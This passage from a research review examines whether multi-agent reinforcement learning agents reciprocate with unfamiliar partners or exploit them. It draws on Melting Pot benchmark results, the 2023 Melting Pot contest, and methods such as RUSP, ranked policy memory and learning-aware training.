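| | One agent visits seven reciprocators | 33.3 | 10.1 |
| Harvest | Training partners only | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| | Two greedy bots join fourteen agents | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| | Six greedy bots join ten agents | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Cleanup | Training partners only | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| | Three free riders join four agents | 0.0 | 28.4 |
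| | One conditional cleaner joins six agents | 65.8 | 250.5 |
| | Seven copies of one agent | 0.9 | 13.5 |

Harvest gives the clearest evidence of exploitation. Prosocial agents had learned to leave enough apples for the trees to recover, and when everyone did so, they earned four times as much as selfish agents. But greedy bots could eat the apples that the prosocial agents left. With six of these bots present, the prosocial agents earned less than the selfish ones, whose score hardly changed. Agents trained with A3C and with OPRE showed the same pattern.

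In the prisoner's dilemma, two defectors cut the prosocial agents' score by two thirds, from 18.6 to 6.2. Two unconditional cooperators also cut the score, to 13.8, so exploitation cannot explain all of the loss. The drop with cooperators was about 40% as large as the drop with defectors for V-MPO, 46% for A3C and 67% for OPRE. Unfamiliar partners apparently disrupted the agents even without exploiting them.

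The rules may also have hurt cooperators. After each encounter, the player with the lower payoff had to sit out for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. If the payoffs were equal, the player that had not fired the beam sat out. An exploited cooperator therefore lost playing time as well as points, and when two cooperators met, one of them still had to sit out.

The scenario with seven reciprocators did not reward reciprocity as its designers expected. The bots tolerated one defection, and Leibo and colleagues thought the best response was probably to cooperate until near the end, when no time was left for retaliation. Yet selfish V-MPO agents, whose low score with their training partners suggests that they mostly defected, scored more than three times as high as prosocial ones. Selfish A3C agents scored 52.3, not far below the 60.8 of an agent trained in this scenario. A likely reason is that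 the bots, once provoked, defected against everyone they met, so much of the retaliation fell on other bots. In the two-player version from 2022, all the retaliation falls on the offender.

In Cleanup, only the prosocial agents learned to score much better than random. Their score of 13.5 when all seven players were copies of one agent suggests that they had divided the work into fixed jobs, which fails when every player has the same job. They still did well with a bot that cleans only when others do, presumably because some of them cleaned anyway and the bot joined in. The selfish agents' score of 65.8 with this bot is harder to explain, since the bot should not have cleaned if they never did. Either some selfish agents cleaned occasionally or the bot did not follow its script perfectly.

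A low score can also come from failing to adapt. In an eight-player Stag Hunt, two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and a hare hunter always gets 2. Prosocial OPRE agents earned 41.6 with their training partners, the best result of any group. When one joined seven hare hunters, it earned 2.4, barely above the 1.3 earned by acting at random, while a selfish OPRE agent earned 26.4. Leibo and colleagues describe such prosocial agents as exploitable by defectors because they had learned only to cooperate. But hare hunters get the same payoff whatever their partner does, so the agent scored low mainly because it kept hunting stag.

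Across the whole suite, prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones. Leibo and colleagues concluded that, to do well, agents would probably need to balance selfishness and prosociality according to the situation.

### The 2022 results

Agapiou and colleagues trained each kind of agent three times per game. They gave A3C a component that adjusts for differences in reward size between games, and renamed it ACB. ACB moved from last place to first, ahead of V-MPO and OPRE. The researchers had not tuned any of the algorithms carefully and presented the results as a rough guide to what standard methods could do.

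Prosocial agents again did worse overall, but they had the best scores in Cleanup, the Stag Hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and some versions of Harvest. In 2021, selfish agents had won five of the seven prisoner's dilemma tests. One possible reason for the change is that both players now left the game for the same short time after each encounter, so exploited cooperators no longer lost extra playing time. The scenarios and algorithms had also changed, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

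To compare games with different rewards, both studies converted returns to a scale on which the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1:

normalized score = (agent's return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

Melting Pot compared trained agents' scores with those of an agent that acts at random and an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained directly in the test scenario. Neither score is a reliable limit on performance. In a 2021 Cleanup scenario with three free riders, the exploiters earned nothing because they were also selfish and didn't do the cleaning that rewards depended on.

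The Coin Game produced the most misleading result, because the random agent did so badly that every trained population looked good by comparison. When Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

### What the score measures

Agapiou and colleagues chose the focal agents' return as the main measure partly because it works in every game, whereas the total return of all players, for example, is always zero in a purely competitive game. But focal agents can score well on this measure in ways that lower the strangers' returns. In the Coin Game, agents earn most by cooperating in the four scenarios with reciprocating bots. In the other three, the partner is an unconditional cooperator, a constant defector or one of the two at random, and agents earn most by taking every coin. A population that cooperated only with the reciprocating bots would therefore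 score higher than one with a prosocial disposition, which would lose points by sparing the unconditional cooperator's coins.

Leibo and colleagues separately measured how the unfamiliar bots fared in scenarios where focal agents did not outnumber them. On average, the bots earned more alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones, although the prosocial agents themselves scored lower. The main exceptions were games that the prosocial agents had never learned to play well. In Chicken, prosocial agents greatly increased the bots' average return but made the bots' returns slightly less equal, probably because only some bots found a prosocial agent to exploit.

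The scores also depend on which bots serve as the unfamiliar co-players. The bots behave in many different ways, but only in ways that a designer thought of and managed to train, often with the same basic network design as the agents under test. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest whose organizers nonetheless ranked the entries by focal return with bots made in the same way.

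## Did the winners of the Melting Pot contest win by cooperating?

The winning team's agents cooperated closely with one another, but there is little sign that they cooperated with strangers in general. They followed hand-written rules, some of which existed only to distinguish the team's own agents from everyone else's. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rules favored defection. Trivedi and colleagues, who ran the 2023 contest, found that high-scoring teams often left the unfamiliar bots with low scores.

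The organizers had hoped to encourage agents that reach their own goals in ways that also benefit the group, whoever their partners are. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Cooperative AI Contest*, described settings in which agents have to cooperate to earn a high return. But the contest ranked teams by focal return, which can reward exploiting strangers. In one public scenario, a focal agent played the prisoner's dilemma with unconditional cooperators. Cooperating is especially unrewarding there because, as Agapiou and colleagues note, the cooperators compete for the same resources, which often run out.

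### The contest

Teams entered agents for four games: an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, seven-player Cleanup, sixteen-player Allelopathic Harvest, and nine-player Territory. In Allelopathic Harvest, players plant and eat berries. Players have favorite colors, but the most common color ripens faster, so a player may do better by planting a color it likes less. In Territory, players claim walls by painting them. They can also destroy walls and permanently eliminate each other.

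| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best earlier baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice generalization | 12 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final evaluation | 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

In the development phase, teams could study the bots' code. In the ten-day practice phase, they saw only their scores but could keep adjusting their agents. For the final evaluation, each team chose up to three of its existing entries, and the best one counted.

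The 12 practice scenarios were among the final 51, so teams had some feedback on almost a quarter of the final test. The other held-out scenarios varied the public ones, for example by changing the number of bots or mixing different kinds. Trivedi and colleagues concluded afterward that the final scenarios were probably more like the public ones than they had intended. The contest therefore tested agents with new bots, but often of a kind the teams had prepared for.

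AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest, normalized scores so that 1 matched the best earlier baseline, then averaged them within each world and across the four worlds. Scores had no upper limit, so a team could make up for failure in one world with a very high score in another. A team with scores of 2.5, 2.5, 0 and 0 would average 1.25 and beat a team that scored 1.1 in every world. The top two teams had similarly uneven results, doing extremely well in a few worlds and very badly in others.

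### How the teams approached the prisoner's dilemma

Some teams wrote rules by hand, and others used reinforcement learning, usually with extra rewards for behavior they wanted. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the methods of five leading teams, whose agents for the prisoner's dilemma differed greatly.

| Team | Method | Approach to the prisoner's dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
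| Marlshmallows (winner) | Hand-written rules | Collect "defect" resources, or "cooperate" resources if no others are in view |
| monkey_king | Hand-written rules | Cooperate, but defect for good after repeated defections, with the limit set at five |
| Tess-v1 | Reinforcement learning | Extra rewards for cooperating, penalties for collecting "defect" resources |
| MeltingTeam | Reinforcement learning | A reward of 3 for mutual cooperation and 0 for any other outcome |
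| rookie | Reinforcement learning with fixed rules | Each agent starts as either a cooperator or a defector and collects only matching resources |

The winner's agents kept no record of how others had treated them, so they could not reciprocate. Of the five teams, only monkey_king clearly made its agents' cooperation depend on past treatment, and it wrote that rule by hand. Tess-v1 and MeltingTeam changed the rewards so that agents benefited from cooperating regardless of what their partner had done before. These teams' results are therefore weak evidence about whether reciprocity learned from a game's original rewards carries over to unfamiliar partners.

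MeltingTeam thought the ideal agent would cooperate with its own side and defect against everyone else, but it found the two groups hard to tell apart from images alone. It fell back on unconditional cooperation because that generally earned its own agents more than unconditional defection did, not out of concern for strangers. Tess-v1 rewarded its agents for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and for eliminating other players in Territory. An agent's cooperation in one of these games is therefore poor evidence that it is prosocial in general.

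### Recognizing one's own side

Marlshmallows solved the problem that had stopped MeltingTeam by having its agents signal to each other. In Territory, each agent starts by turning and firing its claiming beam in a set pattern, and it treats any neighbor that doesn't do this as a stranger. An agent can usually see only four of the eight other players at the start, so teammates that first meet later fire the beam again. The agents also treat any player that fires the beam more than eight times as a stranger, because no agent needs to signal to more than eight others.

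From then on, the agents take over walls that strangers have claimed, and from step 70 they break through walls to reach more. When they can reach a stranger, they try to eliminate it while staying out of its range.

Trivedi and colleagues describe a recorded episode in which two focal agents shared Territory with a single bot. The focal agents eliminated the bot and then divided the territory peacefully. The bots attack in two of the four public Territory scenarios, so eliminating them there can be self-defense. In the other two scenarios the bots do nothing, and the winner's rules make no exception for inactive bots.

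In Cleanup, the winner's agents first line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others in the line become full-time eaters. One cleaner stops if it sees at least two other players in the water, and the other stops if it sees at least three. Both return to cleaning when they find no apples. These agents clean less when strangers clean more, which is the opposite of reciprocity. Two cleaners are usually enough and extra ones waste their time, so this isn't necessarily selfish, but it lets the team leave the work to others.

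In another Cleanup scenario, the bots start cleaning when a focal agent does. The focal agents again lined up to identify each other, then cleaned to get the bots started and switched to eating apples. Trivedi and colleagues do not consider this necessarily antisocial, but it took advantage of the bots' reciprocity, since the bots cleaned in response to help that soon stopped.

Recognition signals can also fail for trivial reasons. In Allelopathic Harvest, the rookie team wanted its agents to identify themselves by turning blue, a color few players used. But the tool it used to display the game swapped red and blue, and the team noticed only on the last day.

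The contest teams designed their conventions so that strangers would not follow them, whereas the conventions in Hanabi and Overcooked arose by accident. The teams' agents could then cooperate with each other without being generous to anyone else, and the scoring rule rewarded this combination.

### What this means for learned agents

Unfamiliar partners did worse with hand-written entries than with learned ones. Trivedi and colleagues had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between their own side and the bots, and had not considered that people might write rules to exploit it. The winner's behavior therefore shows what the scoring rule rewards, but is much weaker evidence about how agents that learn to reciprocate treat unfamiliar partners.

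We should be careful about giving the learned agents credit for their milder behavior, because they may have lacked the opportunity to learn to exploit strangers. An agent that trains only with its own population never meets a stranger, so it has no reason to learn to recognize one. If training included strangers worth exploiting, and the agent could tell them from its own population, reward maximization would favor the same discrimination that the winner wrote by hand.

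One team's experience training agents is more directly relevant to reciprocity. In Allelopathic Harvest, Tess-v1 rewarded agents for planting red berries and for removing players that planted other colors. When the agents trained only with each other, they all soon planted red, and with nobody left to punish, they lost the habit of punishing. The team restored it by having eight of the sixteen players act at random, and later twelve.

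This resembles the case of a learner trained only with tit-for-tat, except that these agents had learned to punish and then stopped because their own success left them nothing to punish. The evidence is a designer's observation during development, not a controlled experiment, and an added reward led the agents to punish. Still, it shows how self-play can produce agents that look cooperative together but are poorly prepared for a stranger that does not cooperate.

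### Inferring abilities from scores

A high average score can come from different strengths. To separate them, the organizers tagged each of the 51 final scenarios with what it requires of an agent, such as forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used these tags to estimate the abilities of 26 entries from twelve teams. All five researchers had also worked on the contest report.

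They fitted a separate model to each entry, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The model predicts an entry's score in a scenario by multiplying one factor for each ability:

predicted score = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇

If the scenario requires ability j, the factor λⱼ is θⱼ, the estimated probability that the entry has that ability. Otherwise, λⱼ is ρ, which Tešić and colleagues call the base chance and which is the same for every ability the scenario does not require. Because the factors multiply, strength in one ability cannot fully make up for weakness in another.

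The Bayesian estimation starts by treating every value of θⱼ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then shifts toward the values that best explain the observed scores. If an entry does much worse in scenarios that require reciprocity, its estimate for reciprocity falls.

The winner's best entry had estimates of 0.837 for ρ and 0.416 for reciprocity. Its predicted score is 0.837⁷, or 0.29, in a scenario with none of the seven demands, and 0.837⁶ × 0.416, or 0.14, in a scenario that demands only reciprocity. One entry from a lower-ranked team had estimates of 0.806 and 0.834, which give predicted scores of 0.22 and 0.23. The winner's predicted score is therefore higher than this entry's when no prosocial ability is needed, but lower when only reciprocity is needed.

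Other results support the same conclusion. The winner's three entries had estimates between 0.44 and 0.61 for following conventions, while another team's entry reached 0.73. Estimates for forgiveness and teaching differed little between entries. Higher-scoring entries, including several that used reinforcement learning, generally had higher base chances. Tešić and colleagues find it plausible that the leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability.

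The winner's clearest strength was in visitor scenarios, where two of its entries had estimates above 0.97 and no other team's entry exceeded about 0.75. Coordination with teammates cannot fully explain this, since a visiting agent has few or none. But a high score as a visitor does not show whether the agent fitted in with its hosts or exploited them. The public scenarios included visits to unconditional cooperators and to bots that did nothing, and a selfish agent could do well in both.

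### How much the profiles can show

The result for base chance is weaker evidence than it looks. Most scenarios lack most of the seven demands, so ρ enters nearly every prediction several times. An entry that did better in every scenario by the same proportion would also get a higher ρ. We would therefore expect roughly this pattern if the top entries were more competent overall, which Tešić and colleagues offer as one explanation. The winner's low estimate for reciprocity is better evidence, because it depends on how the entry's results in one kind of scenario compare with its results in others.

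Even that estimate is based on the entry's own returns, not on how it treated other agents. An agent that exploited reciprocating bots would score well in those scenarios, which would raise the model's estimate for reciprocity.

Differences between game worlds may also confound the results, because the model does not account for which world a scenario belongs to. In a separate analysis of eight entries, Trivedi and colleagues rated the winner's best entry the worst at the prisoner's dilemma. If many of the scenarios tagged for reciprocity came from that game, a low estimate for reciprocity could partly reflect other weaknesses there, such as slow collection of resources. The winner's preference for defecting is an obvious possible cause, but the scores alone cannot confirm it.

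The tags were a limited tool. Several of the original 16 were exact duplicates. Teaching and sanctioning applied to the same scenarios, so a high estimate for teaching could equally be an estimate for sanctioning. Time pressure, partner choice and ostracism also applied to the same scenarios as one another. Tešić and colleagues removed the duplicates, then removed every tag that was not associated with lower scores, because each tag marks a demand that should make a scenario harder. Seven tags remained, and some of them applied to only a few scenarios.

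There were also fewer independent observations than data points. Most entries had 816 data points, each an average over five episodes, but they all came from the same 51 scenarios. Repeating episodes makes the score in a scenario more precise but adds no new kinds of stranger. Tešić and colleagues tested the model's predictions on a fifth of the averages, which they had held back, but these mostly came from scenarios already used to fit the model. Even so, the predictions were poor for several entries. They interpreted profiles only where the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores, a low bar that still excluded some entries.

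The profiles do make it doubtful that the ranking measured cooperation. They are too rough to show which team was the most cooperative.

### Scoring the strangers' returns

Leibo and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the bots' returns could indicate how trained agents might affect people. After the contest, Trivedi and colleagues returned to this idea and recommended using several measures of social welfare. A single encounter in the 2022 version of the prisoner's dilemma shows how much the choice of measure matters.

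| The stranger | The agent | Agent's return | Stranger's return | Total | Worst-off player | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | **6** | **3** | **9** |
| Cooperates | Defects | **5** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 5 | **5** | 0 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | **1** | 1 | 2 | **1** | **1** |

The contest measures only the agent's own return, so the agent scores highest by defecting against both the cooperator and the defector. If the stranger's return is added, the agent scores higher by cooperating with the cooperator, but also by letting the defector exploit it. Unconditional cooperators could then outscore reciprocators, except where retaliation makes a stranger more cooperative later. If the score is instead the return of the worst-off player or the product of the two returns, the agent does best by cooperating with the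 cooperator and defecting against the defector.

Any of these three measures would weaken the incentive to sort players into friends and strangers. If everyone's return counted equally, a team in Territory would gain nothing by merely transferring walls from a bot to its own agents. Recognizing players would still help agents decide whom to punish, but a player's past conduct would be a better guide than its team.

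Low returns for bots would still need to be compared with a baseline. A bot that does nothing in Territory earns little whoever it plays with, and a greedy bot may earn less because an agent rightly defended itself. A fair score would compare each bot's return with what the same bot earns alongside other agents, and would report the focal return separately so that naive cooperators did not look better than they are. Hand-written agents could probably exploit that score too. The organizers' next competition, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, used agents built on language models instead.

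## Does training with many kinds of partner make reciprocity transfer?

Training with varied partners teaches agents to adapt to unfamiliar ones, and in the prisoner's dilemma it can lead agents that train together to cooperate with each other. But it also teaches them to exploit partners that never retaliate. An agent can therefore become much better at adapting to unfamiliar partners without becoming more cooperative toward them.

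Training with many kinds of partner is meant to make an agent learn from its partner's behavior, since it cannot know its partner in advance. In Baker's example, a learner meets tit-for-tat in half its games and a constant defector in the other half. It learns to follow its partner's lead, cooperating with tit-for-tat and defecting against the defector. Selfish learners that train only with each other soon all defect, so they never meet the variety of partners that would make following a partner's lead worthwhile.

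The table shows what several policies earn with the worked example's payoffs and a 0.9 chance of another round. The adaptive agent probes its partner with one early defection, as before, but keeps defecting if the partner also defected in the first round.

| Policy | Constant defector | Tit-for-tat | Unconditional cooperator | Average, first two partners | Average, all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
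| Always cooperate | −20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Always defect | 0 | 4 | 40 | 2 | 14.7 |
| Tit-for-tat | −2 | 20 | 20 | 9 | 12.7 |
| Adaptive | 0 | 18.4 | 38.2 | 9.2 | 18.9 |

If all partners are defectors or tit-for-tat players, tit-for-tat does almost as well as the adaptive policy. If a third of them are unconditional cooperators, tit-for-tat earns less than constant defection. In both cases an agent benefits from identifying what kind of partner it has, but in the second it earns most by exploiting the cooperators.

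### Rewards that change from game to game

Baker created variety by changing the agents' rewards in every training game. The method, randomized uncertain social preferences (RUSP), first splits the agents into groups at random. Agents in the same group then share rewards in random proportions. With two agents, each one maximizes

(1 − w) × its own payoff + w × its partner's payoff

where w is 0 if they are in different groups. Each agent sees only a noisy estimate of its own weight and its partner's. The amount of noise also varies independently between the agents, so one may know much more than the other about whether they are on the same side.

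In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the worked example, an agent with w above one third does best to cooperate, even in a single round with a defector. Two agents share a group in half of the games, and w is above one third in three quarters of those, so an agent has a reason to cooperate regardless of its partner in three eighths of all games. In the half where the two don't share a group, it has no stake in its partner's payoff. RUSP therefore produces both generous and selfish training partners without anyone programming them.

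Baker tested the agents with reward sharing and noise turned off, so each agent received only its own reward and could observe this without error. Each game lasted 10 rounds, but the agents could not observe this length. Agents trained without RUSP defected against each other, while those trained with it cooperated with copies of themselves and learned to do so faster when training allowed larger noise. The RUSP agents also defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. The results are averages over ten training runs.

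This shows that the agents' cooperation depended on what their partner did, but it doesn't show how well they treated the unconditional cooperator. Baker reports only the difference between the two defection counts. A difference of five could mean five defections against the defector and none against the cooperator, or ten and five. The threshold for calling a policy reciprocal, one extra defection against the defector, is also very low. An agent that defected against the cooperator in nine of the ten rounds would still pass if it defected against the defector in all ten.

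Further experiments support the idea that agents learn to reciprocate because they are uncertain about their partner. When both agents saw the same noisy estimates, neither could learn anything about their relationship from the other's behavior, and both learned to defect. When their estimates differed but were equally noisy, they cooperated with each other but often kept cooperating with the constant defector. When agents in a group shared rewards equally and without noise, reciprocity never emerged.

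Baker also found that reciprocity emerged much more stably when each agent had a 10% chance during training of being replaced by a randomly chosen earlier version. This probably helped because the agents kept meeting behavior that the current versions had abandoned, such as frequent defection. Tess-v1's random players served a similar purpose in the Melting Pot contest.

### Judging players by watching them

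Baker also tested indirect reciprocity, in which an agent's behavior toward a player depends on how that player has treated others. In each game, three agents played rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in randomly chosen pairs, and all three could see every move. Each agent had an identifying code that changed between games, so the others could recognize it within a game but not across games.

In the first test, the agent watched a program that always cooperated or always defected play with others, then played against it for the first time in the last round. Agents trained with RUSP usually treated the program as it had treated others. Agents trained with selfish rewards, or with reward sharing but no noise, did not learn to do this. Because the RUSP agents had never played with the program before, they must have used what they had observed.

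The second test was harder. The agent first played a few rounds with another RUSP agent, then watched that agent play against a constant defector. Finally, it played against both. Ideally it would cooperate with its earlier partner and defect against the defector. In some training runs it cooperated with its earlier partner up to 60% more often, but the results were far from perfect. Only agents that had trained with noise and often met older versions of other agents learned to track reputations.

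This test is probably harder because the earlier partner also defects when it retaliates against the defector. An agent that only counts defections would count this retaliation against the partner. To get the answer right, the agent has to consider whom the partner defected against. In a later note, Baker mentions that reputations emerged much more reliably when training also included preferences for harming others.

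*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) also studies learned reputation. In one experiment, a learner trained with fixed partners that followed known rules for judging others and acting on those judgments. The learner still told partners apart when the researchers disabled direct reciprocity, which suggests that it was using their reputations. However, the partners already followed consistent rules, which made reputation much easier to learn than in Baker's experiment, where no agent started with such rules.

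### Where uncertainty mattered less

In Cleanup and Harvest, Baker found that random reward sharing led to high group rewards with or without noise, so the need to read an uncertain partner cannot explain why those agents cooperated. A simpler explanation is that sharing rewards in training gave them experience of cooperation that selfish learners never get. These experiments measured the agents' joint performance but did not test them with unfamiliar partners.

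Agents trained with RUSP also formed alliances. In Prisoner's Buddy, two agents that choose each other gain 2 each, while an agent whose choice is not returned loses 2. Groups of five selfish agents formed no pairs, but RUSP agents formed pairs that usually lasted the whole game. In Oasis, three agents can attack each other and compete for food that can keep only two of them alive. Among agents trained with the most noise, up to 90% of the deaths in a game happened to the same agent, because the other two worked together to keep it away from the food. Agents can thus learn to be reliable partners to some players at the expense of others.

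Four referees reviewed the paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Two considered it ground-breaking, and the other two thought it was not ready for publication (*Meta Review*, 2020). The reviewer who summarized their assessments found the method simple and compelling but could not tell how robust it was.

### Random strategies as training partners

Programming the partners is a more direct way to create variety. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the prisoner's dilemma from the worked example, but with all payoffs halved, so mutual cooperation gives each player 1.

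Each agent played half of its games with another learning agent and half with a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Games lasted 100 rounds. The learning agents could remember the whole game but were not told what kind of partner they had.

Weis and colleagues tried both A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and predictive policy improvement, which trains a network to predict how a game will continue and uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead before each move. With both methods, learning agents came to cooperate with each other, on average over ten random seeds.

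Two further experiments led to mutual defection instead of cooperation. In one, the agents trained only with another learning agent, without the random strategies. In the other, they met the same partners as before, but the researchers told them at the start of each game whether they faced a learner or a fixed strategy and, if fixed, its probabilities.

The second experiment is especially informative because it kept the variety of strategies and removed only the need to work out who the partner was. Cooperation should have survived this change if meeting many strategies were enough to produce it. The first experiment is slightly harder to interpret for the predictive method, because the researchers also removed the random strategies from the games used to prepare its network. But A2C had no such preparation and also ended in defection.

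Only about 7% of the random strategies meet the earlier threshold, which requires steady cooperation to raise the partner's rate of cooperation by more than one half. Agents therefore had more reason to defect than to cooperate with most of these partners, so their cooperation with each other must have had another cause.

### How extortion turns into cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues had already proposed an explanation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024). They used both naive learners and learning-aware agents. Like Shaper, the learning-aware agents remember many games with the same partner and can influence what that partner learns.

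When a learning-aware agent trained with naive learners, it learned to extort them. A naive learner still gains by cooperating with an extorter, such as the one in the earlier example that returns three out of four acts of cooperation. A selfish agent can therefore use extortion to escape mutual defection.

When two extorters meet, each makes cooperation profitable for the other. In that example, one more act of cooperation lowers an extorter's payoff by 2, but the partner's response raises it by 0.75 × 4 = 3 on average. Both therefore learn to return more of the cooperation they receive, and they approach full cooperation as the share they return rises from three quarters toward one. Meulemans and colleagues observed this change when they trained agents first with naive learners and then with one another.

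Agents that started out defecting reached cooperation only when the group included naive learners. In groups of only learning-aware agents, no agent could see a partner learning quickly, so the agents could not discover that conditional cooperation would influence a partner, and they kept defecting against each other. In mixed groups, learning-aware agents gained by extorting the naive learners, and their interactions with each other turned that extortion into cooperation.

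Weis and colleagues argue that an agent can play both parts at once. If it has learned to read its partner and adjust its play during a game, it behaves like a naive learner even though its network stays the same. Another agent can then take advantage of this by changing slowly from one game to the next. They tested each step of this explanation separately:

1. They trained an agent only with random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner and switch to a best response within a single game.
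2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, because the frozen agent responded to incentives by cooperating more.
3. They trained two of these extorters with each other. Both became more cooperative, first within each game and then from one game to the next.

The results matched the explanation well for the predictive method but were less regular for A2C. In the second step, the A2C agent earned about 1.25 per round, more than it could have earned from mutual cooperation, while its frozen counterpart earned about 0.9. The researchers suspect that the A2C agent had found a complicated way to confuse the frozen one. In the third step, A2C agents began to cooperate, but with some random seeds they returned to defection.

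This explanation also accounts for the failure when agents knew who their partners were. An agent that knows its partner can choose a response at the start and does not need to change it during the game. Other agents then cannot influence it, so they have no incentive to cooperate conditionally with it.

### What happens to an unconditional cooperator

An agent that adapts perfectly to an unconditional cooperator exploits it. In Weis and colleagues' game, defecting for all 100 rounds earns the agent 200 instead of 100, while the cooperator loses 100 instead of gaining 100.

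Weis and colleagues found that, partway through training, agents mostly defected within a game once they had identified their partner as a fixed strategy unlike tit-for-tat. With other learners, the same agents began each game by attempting extortion, and cooperation then increased. These results suggest that the agents had learned when cooperation would benefit them, which is useful with a partner that reciprocates but doesn't stop them from exploiting one that cooperates regardless.

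Even after the agents of Meulemans and colleagues had learned to cooperate with each other, they still exploited naive learners. In repeated games, they first got a naive learner to defect less and then took advantage of it toward the end. No one told them which kind of partner they had, so they must have inferred it from the partner's behavior.

The naive learners were sometimes better off despite being exploited. In CleanUp-lite, they did more than their share of the cleaning, but the players also zapped each other less and more apples grew. The naive learners earned more alongside these agents than alongside agents trained by the older methods in the comparison. An agent can therefore make its partner better off while taking an unfair share, so the partner's payoff matters as well as whether the agent exploited it.

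The published difference between the two numbers of defections doesn't show whether Baker's agents exploited the unconditional cooperator. They may have spared it, since their training included many games in which its payoff counted toward their own reward, or they may have exploited it somewhat less often than they punished the defector.

### Saved partners in Melting Pot

Programming a wide range of partners is harder in games with more players and richer worlds. *RPM* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) instead reuses policies from earlier in training. Its method, ranked policy memory, saves the agents' policies as they learn and sorts them by how much reward they earned. At the start of a training game, there is a 50% chance that saved policies replace the current ones. For each player, the method picks a reward level at random and then a policy from that level, so low-reward and high-reward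 policies appear about equally often.

The researchers tested the method in one Melting Pot scenario for each of six games. They report an average improvement of up to about 402% over MAPPO, the standard algorithm they added it to. Percentages can be large when the original score is small, so it is more useful to look at what the agents had to do to score well.

| Game | The unfamiliar bots | What earns the agents most |
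| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Seven that cooperate | Defecting |
| Chicken | Seven that yield | Refusing to yield |
| Cleanup | Four that always clean and never eat | Eating without cleaning |
| Stag Hunt | Seven that hunt stag | Hunting stag |
| Pure Coordination | One that always collects the same color | Choosing a matching color |
| Rational Coordination | One that always collects the same color | Matching, or sometimes choosing a more valuable color |

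In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, agents scored better by taking advantage of generous partners. In Cleanup they let the bots do all the work, though the bots lost nothing by this because they did not eat. The improvement is therefore good evidence that the agents coped better with unfamiliar partners, but in half of the games it is not evidence of reciprocity.

An agent can score highly in the prisoner's dilemma scenario without adapting to its partners, since constant defection is the best response to seven cooperators. Agents with ranked policy memory scored 10.56 in this scenario. Selfish V-MPO agents, which had trained longer but only with each other, scored 21.3 with seven unconditional cooperators in the original Melting Pot study.

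How the method chose among saved policies also mattered. When Qiu and colleagues drew them at random without ranking them by reward, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.22 in Pure Coordination, but only from 10.56 to 9.78 in the prisoner's dilemma. They trained the ranked version with just three seeds, so the smaller difference may be due to chance. Keeping old policies is not enough by itself. Another method that used saved policies, but kept the latest ones 70% of the time, did well in Stag Hunt and Cleanup but poorly in the prisoner's dilemma and both coordination games.

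### Cooperators, defectors and mixed bots

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a wider range of bots in a two-player version of Melting Pot's mining game. A player gets a reward of 1 for mining iron alone. Gold gives each player 8, but only if they mine the same piece within three steps of each other.

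To create training partners, the researchers recorded games between 24 trained agents and used them to train a network that generates new, similar behavior. Their agent, PIP, has networks that predict its partner's location and next move, which helps when the partner is out of sight. They tested PIP with Melting Pot's cooperator, defector and mixed bots, all absent from its training, for 100 episodes each.

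PIP earned an average reward of 213.5 per episode, compared with 171.3 for GAMMA and 153.1 for GOAT, two earlier methods that also train with generated partners. The agents were tested on a larger map than the one they trained on, which makes the test demanding in one respect. But Yang and colleagues report only the trained agent's own reward, averaged over all three bots, so PIP's higher score could have come from meeting the cooperator more often to mine gold, wasting less time waiting for the defector, or both.

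The mining game also gives an agent no reason to exploit a cooperator. Mining gold together gives each player eight times the reward of mining a piece of iron, so a selfish agent wants to cooperate whenever its partner will join it. The risk is wasted time, as in the Stag Hunt. The result therefore bears on whether an agent can read a stranger's intentions, but not on whether it would return a favor when refusing would bring it more reward.

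A cooking game provides better evidence that predicting the partner's behavior helps. Yang and colleagues tested PIP with 12 unfamiliar partners. In the most open kitchen, it scored 249.0, compared with 181.6 without the networks that predict the partner's location and actions. Selfishness cannot explain the difference, because the agent and its partner shared the same reward.

### How unfamiliar were the test partners?

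The agents had never met Baker's two test programs, but they had probably seen similar behavior in training. In many training games, a partner had good reason to cooperate whatever happened, and older versions of the agents may have defected almost constantly. The test therefore shows that agents could respond correctly to clear examples of familiar behavior when their own rewards were purely selfish. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to partners that behave unlike any they trained with.

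The fixed strategies in Weis and colleagues' first step came from the same family as those in training. Tit-for-tat, constant cooperation and constant defection are extreme cases in which each of the five probabilities is 0 or 1. Only one in 100,000 random strategies has all five probabilities within 0.1 of a given extreme case, so agents rarely encountered anything very close to these three in training. They still had to generalize, but from strategies that depended on the same information and also stayed fixed throughout the game.

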